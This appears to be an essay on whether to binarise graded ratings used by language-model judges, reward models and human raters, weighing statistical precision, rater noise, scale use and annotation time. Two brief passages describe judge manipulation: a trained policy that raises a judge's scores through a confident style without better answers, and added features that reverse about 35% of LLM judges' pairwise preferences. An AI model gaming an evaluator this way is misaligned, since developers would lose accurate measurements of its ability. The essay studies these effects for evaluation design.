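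If scores follow a normal distribution, as Cole assumes, the pass rates at two fixed thresholds are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. With a single pass rate, different combinations can give the same result. If 31% of responses score above 1, for example, the mean and standard deviation could be 0.5 and 1, or 0 and 2. Counting partial passes (scores between 0 and 1) as well distinguishes the two cases, because the share above 0 would be 69% in the first and 50% in the second.

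The result depends on the thresholds staying fixed. If the judge becomes stricter or more lenient during training, a change in the grades may come from the judge rather than the policy. Cole's thresholds drifted more than sampling error would explain on both main datasets, MATH and SciBench.

Even exact continuous scores cannot distinguish a policy that has improved in ability from one that has learned a confident style, if the style raises the judge's score on every criterion by the same amount. Cole constructed two such policies with identical grades on all seven criteria, although their model-implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. A finite scale also hides changes within a grade, such as a weak partial pass becoming a strong one.

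Cole tested the stretches with scores from a language model that judged maths and science answers on seven criteria. He stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, giving 14 cases across the two datasets. All 14 changed the distribution of three-level grades but left the pass/fail verdicts unchanged. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected each change at least 96.5% of the time. The test was given both distributions, which a developer would have to estimate, so detection would be harder in practice.

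It is unclear how often this problem occurs in real training. Cole constructed the stretches, and four searches through model outputs found no naturally occurring case that was exactly invisible. The study also didn't check the judge against human raters, and its statistical model fitted a third dataset, of health questions, poorly. The training runs varied the weighting of the criteria but not the number of grades, so they don't show whether three-level rewards produce better policies. Cole recommends keeping at least three grades and checking apparent gains against evidence that doesn't come from the judge, such as known correct answers.

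## Arguments in favour of binarising

Binarising can be the better choice when raters pick grades almost at random, or when a yes/no question is much quicker to answer than a graded one. The most familiar argument, that the decision itself is binary, is weaker because analysts can answer the same yes/no question using graded ratings, often more precisely.

### The decision is binary

Binarising can suit ratings that inform a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a chatbot or whether a filter should show an answer. If every answer rated 4 or 5 is good enough to show, the difference between a 4 and a 5 doesn't affect that decision. The pass rate, meaning the share of answers rated 4 or 5, then measures what the developer needs to know, while an analysis that scores 5s above 4s could favour a version of the chatbot for improvements that don't matter.

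That is a good reason to report a pass rate, but not to discard the grades before estimating it. A pass rate is the probability of reaching a given category, which *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* lists among the quantities that an ordinal model can estimate.

For ratings of a single chatbot with no predictors, the proportional odds model is no more precise than binary data, because it has a separate threshold for each cutpoint and so reproduces the observed pass rates. It can be much more precise when the developer compares two versions. Suppose each version has 400 ratings, distributed roughly as in the earlier chatbot example (5%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 20%), and only a rating of 1 counts as a fail. From binary data, the new version's failure rate of about 5% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The proportional odds model lowers this to 0.8 points, which binary data would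 need about 690 ratings per version to match. The model estimates the difference between versions from the whole scale, and depends on the rare 1s only to place the lowest threshold. With a cut at 4, the standard error falls only from 2.4 to 2.3 points.

The gain in precision depends on the odds ratio being the same at every cutpoint. Suppose the new version multiplies the odds of a rating above each of the three higher cutpoints by 1.5 but receives just as many 1s as the old version. The model would then estimate that about 6% of the old version's ratings are 1s and about 4% of the new version's, although the true rate is 5% for both. If a 1 means a dangerous answer, the developer should prefer the binary estimate, even though it is less precise.

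*Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* acknowledges that strong departures from proportional odds make some estimated probabilities inaccurate. It also discusses clinical trials with too few deaths to analyse separately, where the sponsor and the regulator could agree in advance how far the effect on deaths might differ from the effect on milder outcomes. A developer could do the same for dangerous answers. Allowing almost no difference gives essentially the proportional odds estimate, and allowing a difference of any size gives the binary one.

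### Grades as noise

Raters may agree on which response is better but choose between "slightly better" and "much better" almost arbitrarily. Keeping these grades then adds noise and makes the results worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) formalise this argument as a theorem about ranking in *When Less Is More*.

Each comparison in their model has an outcome k between −K and K, with no ties. The sign shows which item the rater prefers and the size shows how strongly. If γ is the true gap between the two items, the probability of k is proportional to

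exp(φ(sign(k) × γ) + ψ(k))

The function φ rises with the gap and controls the direction of the preference. The function ψ controls how common each size is, and takes the same value for k and −k. Since the first term contains only the sign of k and the second only its size, the probability splits into two factors:

P(k) = P(direction) × P(size)

The second factor doesn't depend on γ, so if raters say "much better" in half of their comparisons between two nearly identical essays, they also say it in half of their comparisons between a good essay and gibberish. Only the direction gives information about the gap, and it follows the Bradley–Terry model if φ(γ) = γ/2.

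Xu and colleagues compare two simple ways to rank items. One counts wins and losses, scoring each comparison as +1 or −1, and the other adds up the grades. The reason that counting does better takes three steps:

- Let m be the share of raters who prefer the better item minus the share who prefer the other. A score of +1 or −1 has a mean of m and a variance of 1 − m².
- Let the size of the grade have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s. The graded score has a mean of mμ and a variance of μ² + s² − m²μ².
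- Dividing the graded score by μ puts both scores on the same scale. Its mean is now m, as for counting, but its variance is 1 − m² + (s/μ)².

If the size of a grade doesn't depend on which item the rater prefers, summing the grades gives the same signal as counting wins, but with more noise. When wins count as +1, losses count as −1 and grades are divided by their mean size μ, the extra variance per comparison is (s/μ)², where s is the standard deviation of the sizes. If sizes of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the extra variance is 1/6. Matching the precision of 100 binary comparisons then requires about 117 graded ones when 60% of raters prefer the better item, and about 146 when 90% do.

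Xu and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the chance of misranking two items by counting becomes negligible relative to the chance of misranking them by summing. They extend the result to rankings of many items. The absolute difference between the two chances is usually small. With 101 comparisons and 60% agreement, the chance of a wrong order is about 2% with counting and 3% with summing. Their limits on the noise also imply that summing needs only slightly more comparisons than counting when items are closely matched. With three grades, it needs at most 26% more if stronger grades are never more common than weaker ones.

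The theorem applies only once there are enough comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' simulations of two items, summing sometimes did better in smaller samples, because they score a tie as an error and counting produces more ties. With two comparisons and 60% agreement, counting puts the better item ahead 36% of the time and ties 48% of the time, while summing puts it ahead 52% of the time. If a coin toss settled ties, both methods would be right 60% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' model, counting with a coin toss is at least as accurate as summing at any sample size.

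### Do real grades depend on the gap?

The theorem is correct, but it relies on the premise that the size of a preference is unrelated to the true gap between the two items. Xu and colleagues motivate their model with three datasets: margins of victory in NBA basketball, differences between users' film ratings, and differences between GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. In all three, large differences are rarer than small ones. This fits their model, but it would also happen if large differences reflected large true gaps and most true gaps were small. Their model also implies, implausibly, that when a strong basketball team wins, its margin is no larger on average against a weak opponent than against an equal one.

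A developer with several ratings per pair can test the premise by checking whether raters say "much better" more often when they agree more about which response is better. In the proportional odds model with thresholds at ±1.10, half of the raters who prefer one of two equally good responses call it much better, compared with 91% of those who prefer the better response when the reward gap is 3. In the model that Xu and colleagues use, the share would be the same in both cases.

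If the proportional odds model is right, summing the grades ranks items more accurately than counting wins. With grades of ±1 and ±2 and closely matched items, 100 graded comparisons rank as accurately as about 122 binary ones. Real raters may fall between the two models. Some may follow the proportional odds model, while others choose the direction in the same way but pick "slightly" or "much" at random, with equal probability. Summing would still rank closely matched items better unless about two-thirds or more of the raters picked the strength at random.

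Some real grades may be nearly that noisy. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved training grades up or down by one level, their reward model's accuracy barely changed. This result comes from one dataset and one training method, but it is better evidence for the premise than the rarity of large differences.

Even when sizes are pure noise, an analyst doesn't have to discard them. In the model used by Xu and colleagues, the likelihood depends on the gap only through the direction, so fitting the full model to graded data gives the same ranking as fitting it to binary data. The harm comes from adding up the grades as if "much better" always counted two or three times as much as "slightly better". The theorem is therefore a good argument against summing noisy grades this way, but it doesn't prove that grades are uninformative.

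Xu and colleagues also tested both methods on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They kept films with at least 200 ratings and calculated how much higher each user had rated one film than another, leaving out ties. For each pair of films, they used 70% of these differences to decide which film was better, by counting or by summing, and the other 30% to test the decision. Over 100 repetitions, counting was more accurate, with a P-value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷⁷. This P-value probably overstates the certainty, because many of the pairs share films and users, and it doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

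The accuracy measure also favoured counting. It was the share of held-out comparisons whose direction was predicted correctly, so it ignored how much each user preferred a film. Suppose six of ten users rate film A one star higher than film B, and four rate B two stars higher than A. Counting users puts A first, while summing the star differences puts B first by eight stars to six. Predicting A is correct for 60% of users and predicting B for only 40%, so counting scores higher on this measure even though B has the higher average rating. The MovieLens result is useful to a developer who wants to predict which of two films a user will prefer, but it can't show whether the sizes of the rating differences help to predict how strongly.

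### Raters who use the scale differently

Summing ratings gives extra influence to people who spread their ratings widely. A user who rates films either 1 or 5 counts four times as much in each comparison as one who rates them 3 or 4, even if their opinions are equally strong. Counting wins gives both users the same influence, which may partly explain why it did well on MovieLens.

For ratings of single answers, binarising solves only part of this problem. Suppose three raters agree about the quality of four answers, A to D, but use the five-point scale differently:

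| Rater | A | B | C | D | Passes with a cut at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A and B |
| Narrow range | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | A and B |
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | None |

Binarising gives the wide-range and narrow-range raters identical labels. It doesn't help with the strict rater, whose whole scale has shifted. If the wide-range rater judged an old version of a chatbot and the strict rater judged equally good answers from a new one, the pass rate would appear to fall from 50% to 0%. Asking whether each answer is acceptable wouldn't solve this either, because the strict rater would probably have a stricter standard for that too.

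The best remedy is to have each rater judge both versions, so that a rater's strictness affects both equally. If the developer has already collected the ratings, they can subtract each rater's average from that rater's ratings, or fit an ordinal model in which each rater's thresholds can shift up or down. Both corrections work better if the developer assigned answers to raters at random.

The argument for binarising is stronger when raters compare items directly. If three raters all place A above C, they give the same binary preference label, even if they differ in how strict they are or how much of the scale they use. However, the label also removes any real difference in how strongly they prefer A to C.

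In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), binarising hid a difference in scale use. A person and a language model labelled another model's answers on a five-level rubric, with a kappa of only 0.42, which the paper attributes to a systematic difference in how the language model applied the scale. After binarising, kappa was 0.76, so the two seem to have put the dividing line in much the same place. When a second person replaced the language model, kappa was either 0.45 or 0.54 on the five levels (the paper gives both figures) and 0.68 after binarising. The binary labels were therefore less sensitive to the difference in scale use, but someone who saw only those labels would have thought the language model was a more reliable rater than the second person.

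### Faster and clearer questions

A yes/no question spares raters the finer distinctions of a five-point scale. If they answer faster as a result, the same budget buys more ratings. But one five-point rating is worth 1.33 binary ratings that split the scale between 3 and 4, so a yes/no question is more efficient only if it takes less than 75% as long to answer.

This condition is demanding because raters have to read the answer either way, so a yes/no question can save at most the time they would spend choosing among five grades. Even if the yes/no choice were instant, choosing a grade would have to take at least a third as long as reading for the saving to reach a quarter of the total time. That is 20 seconds for an answer that takes 60 seconds to read, and two seconds for one that takes six. Binary questions are therefore most likely to save enough time when raters judge short texts or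 images.

Timing studies of related tasks suggest that reading takes most of the time when texts are long. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to read a difficult question and two long responses. Choosing the better response took 419 seconds on average. Annotators who also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and marked their reasons took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, although they highlighted about five passages per response. Whitfill and Slocum's payment question added a similar 6–10%. Neither study compared a yes/no question with a five-point one, but both added much more work than three extra options would.

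Very long scales aren't necessarily slow to use. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a thesis on testing search engines, had crowd workers rate the relevance of documents either on a slider from 0 to 100 or by typing a number with no upper limit. After the first document, the times differed by about 5 seconds, out of a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The thesis recommends the slider over binary and four-level scales because it gives finer ratings that still agree well with the older labels. The binary and four-level labels didn't come from crowd workers, so the thesis didn't test whether the same workers would have given better or faster binary ratings.

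The number of grades may also matter less than what people are judging. *How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?* (Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many workers a study needs to detect differences reliably. The number depended on the search topic, while the relevance scale had a limited effect. A short pilot on the actual task may therefore help a developer more than the figure of 1.33.

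Evidence on reliability gives some support to short scales, but not specifically to binary ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match exactly. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. The human panel's reliability was between 0.94 and 0.96 on all three scales.

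The shortest scale did best overall, but the longest came close behind, so performance didn't decline steadily as scales got longer. The best scale also depended on the task. It was 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers and 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so even the 0–5 scale allowed many more than six scores. Li and colleagues didn't test a binary scale, but they cite earlier research in which people rated generated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or binary ones.

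A question with two options can still be unclear. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a second annotation pass over 50 chatbot conversations. Kappa was 0.62 for a yes/no question about factual accuracy, and 0.78 for each of the two graded ratings, satisfaction and helpfulness. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the graded ratings have a weighted kappa. The disagreements about accuracy were mostly over borderline cases in which one pass treated an omission as a factual gap and the other didn't. A clearer definition would help with this, whatever the number of options.

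Yes/no questions can also measure something other than what the developer wants to know. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), each toxicity label is the share of annotators who called a text toxic. Language models' toxicity scores correlated comparatively weakly with these labels, and the paper suggests this may be because the labels measure how many people object to a text, not how toxic it is.

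A forced choice can be easier to manipulate than separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges by adding features that appeal to a judge without making the answer better. This reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences between two responses, but only 9% of the outcomes when the judges scored each response separately. The result is a reason not to assume that a simpler output is more robust, but it doesn't show that binary labels are generally fragile, because the two methods differ in more than the number of options.

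### Results that are easier to explain

People need no statistical training to understand "87% of answers were acceptable", whereas an odds ratio of 1.5 puzzles many of them. A pass rate at a fixed cutpoint also doesn't assume proportional odds, so it remains valid even if the odds ratio varies along the scale. This helps when regulators, customers or managers have to act on the result.

Binarising makes results easier to present, but a developer who keeps the original ratings can still report pass rates. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* suggests showing results as stacked bars, with one colour for each category. It also gives a formula that converts an odds ratio into the chance that a random rating from one group is higher than a random rating from the other, with ties counted as half. An odds ratio of 1.5 becomes about 57%, which is nearly as easy to explain as a pass rate.

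Binary analyses also make assumptions once they include predictors. An ordinary logistic regression that controls for prompt difficulty assumes that the new version multiplies the odds of a pass by the same factor on easy and hard prompts. Binarising the ratings doesn't make this assumption more likely to be true.

In *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026) argue for simplicity, though with predictors instead of ratings. They wanted to identify heart patients at risk of catching an infection in hospital, but only 16 of their 870 patients had caught one. A traditional rule of thumb is ten cases per predictor, so a regression with four predictors would need about 40. They instead gave each patient one point for each of four risk factors: diabetes, a urinary catheter, weak heart function and a stay of more than five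 days. Staff can add up the points at the bedside, and the infection rate rose with the total.

Most of the statistical benefit comes from fixing the weights in advance, not from making the predictors binary. A regression estimates one coefficient for length of stay whether it enters as a number of days or as a yes/no variable, so binarising it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. The yes/no version is easier to add up by hand, but it treats a stay of six days the same as one of sixty. Similarly, a developer who uses a checklist to rate chatbot answers and has few examples of failure has good reason to give each criterion a fixed weight, but can still let raters award partial credit.
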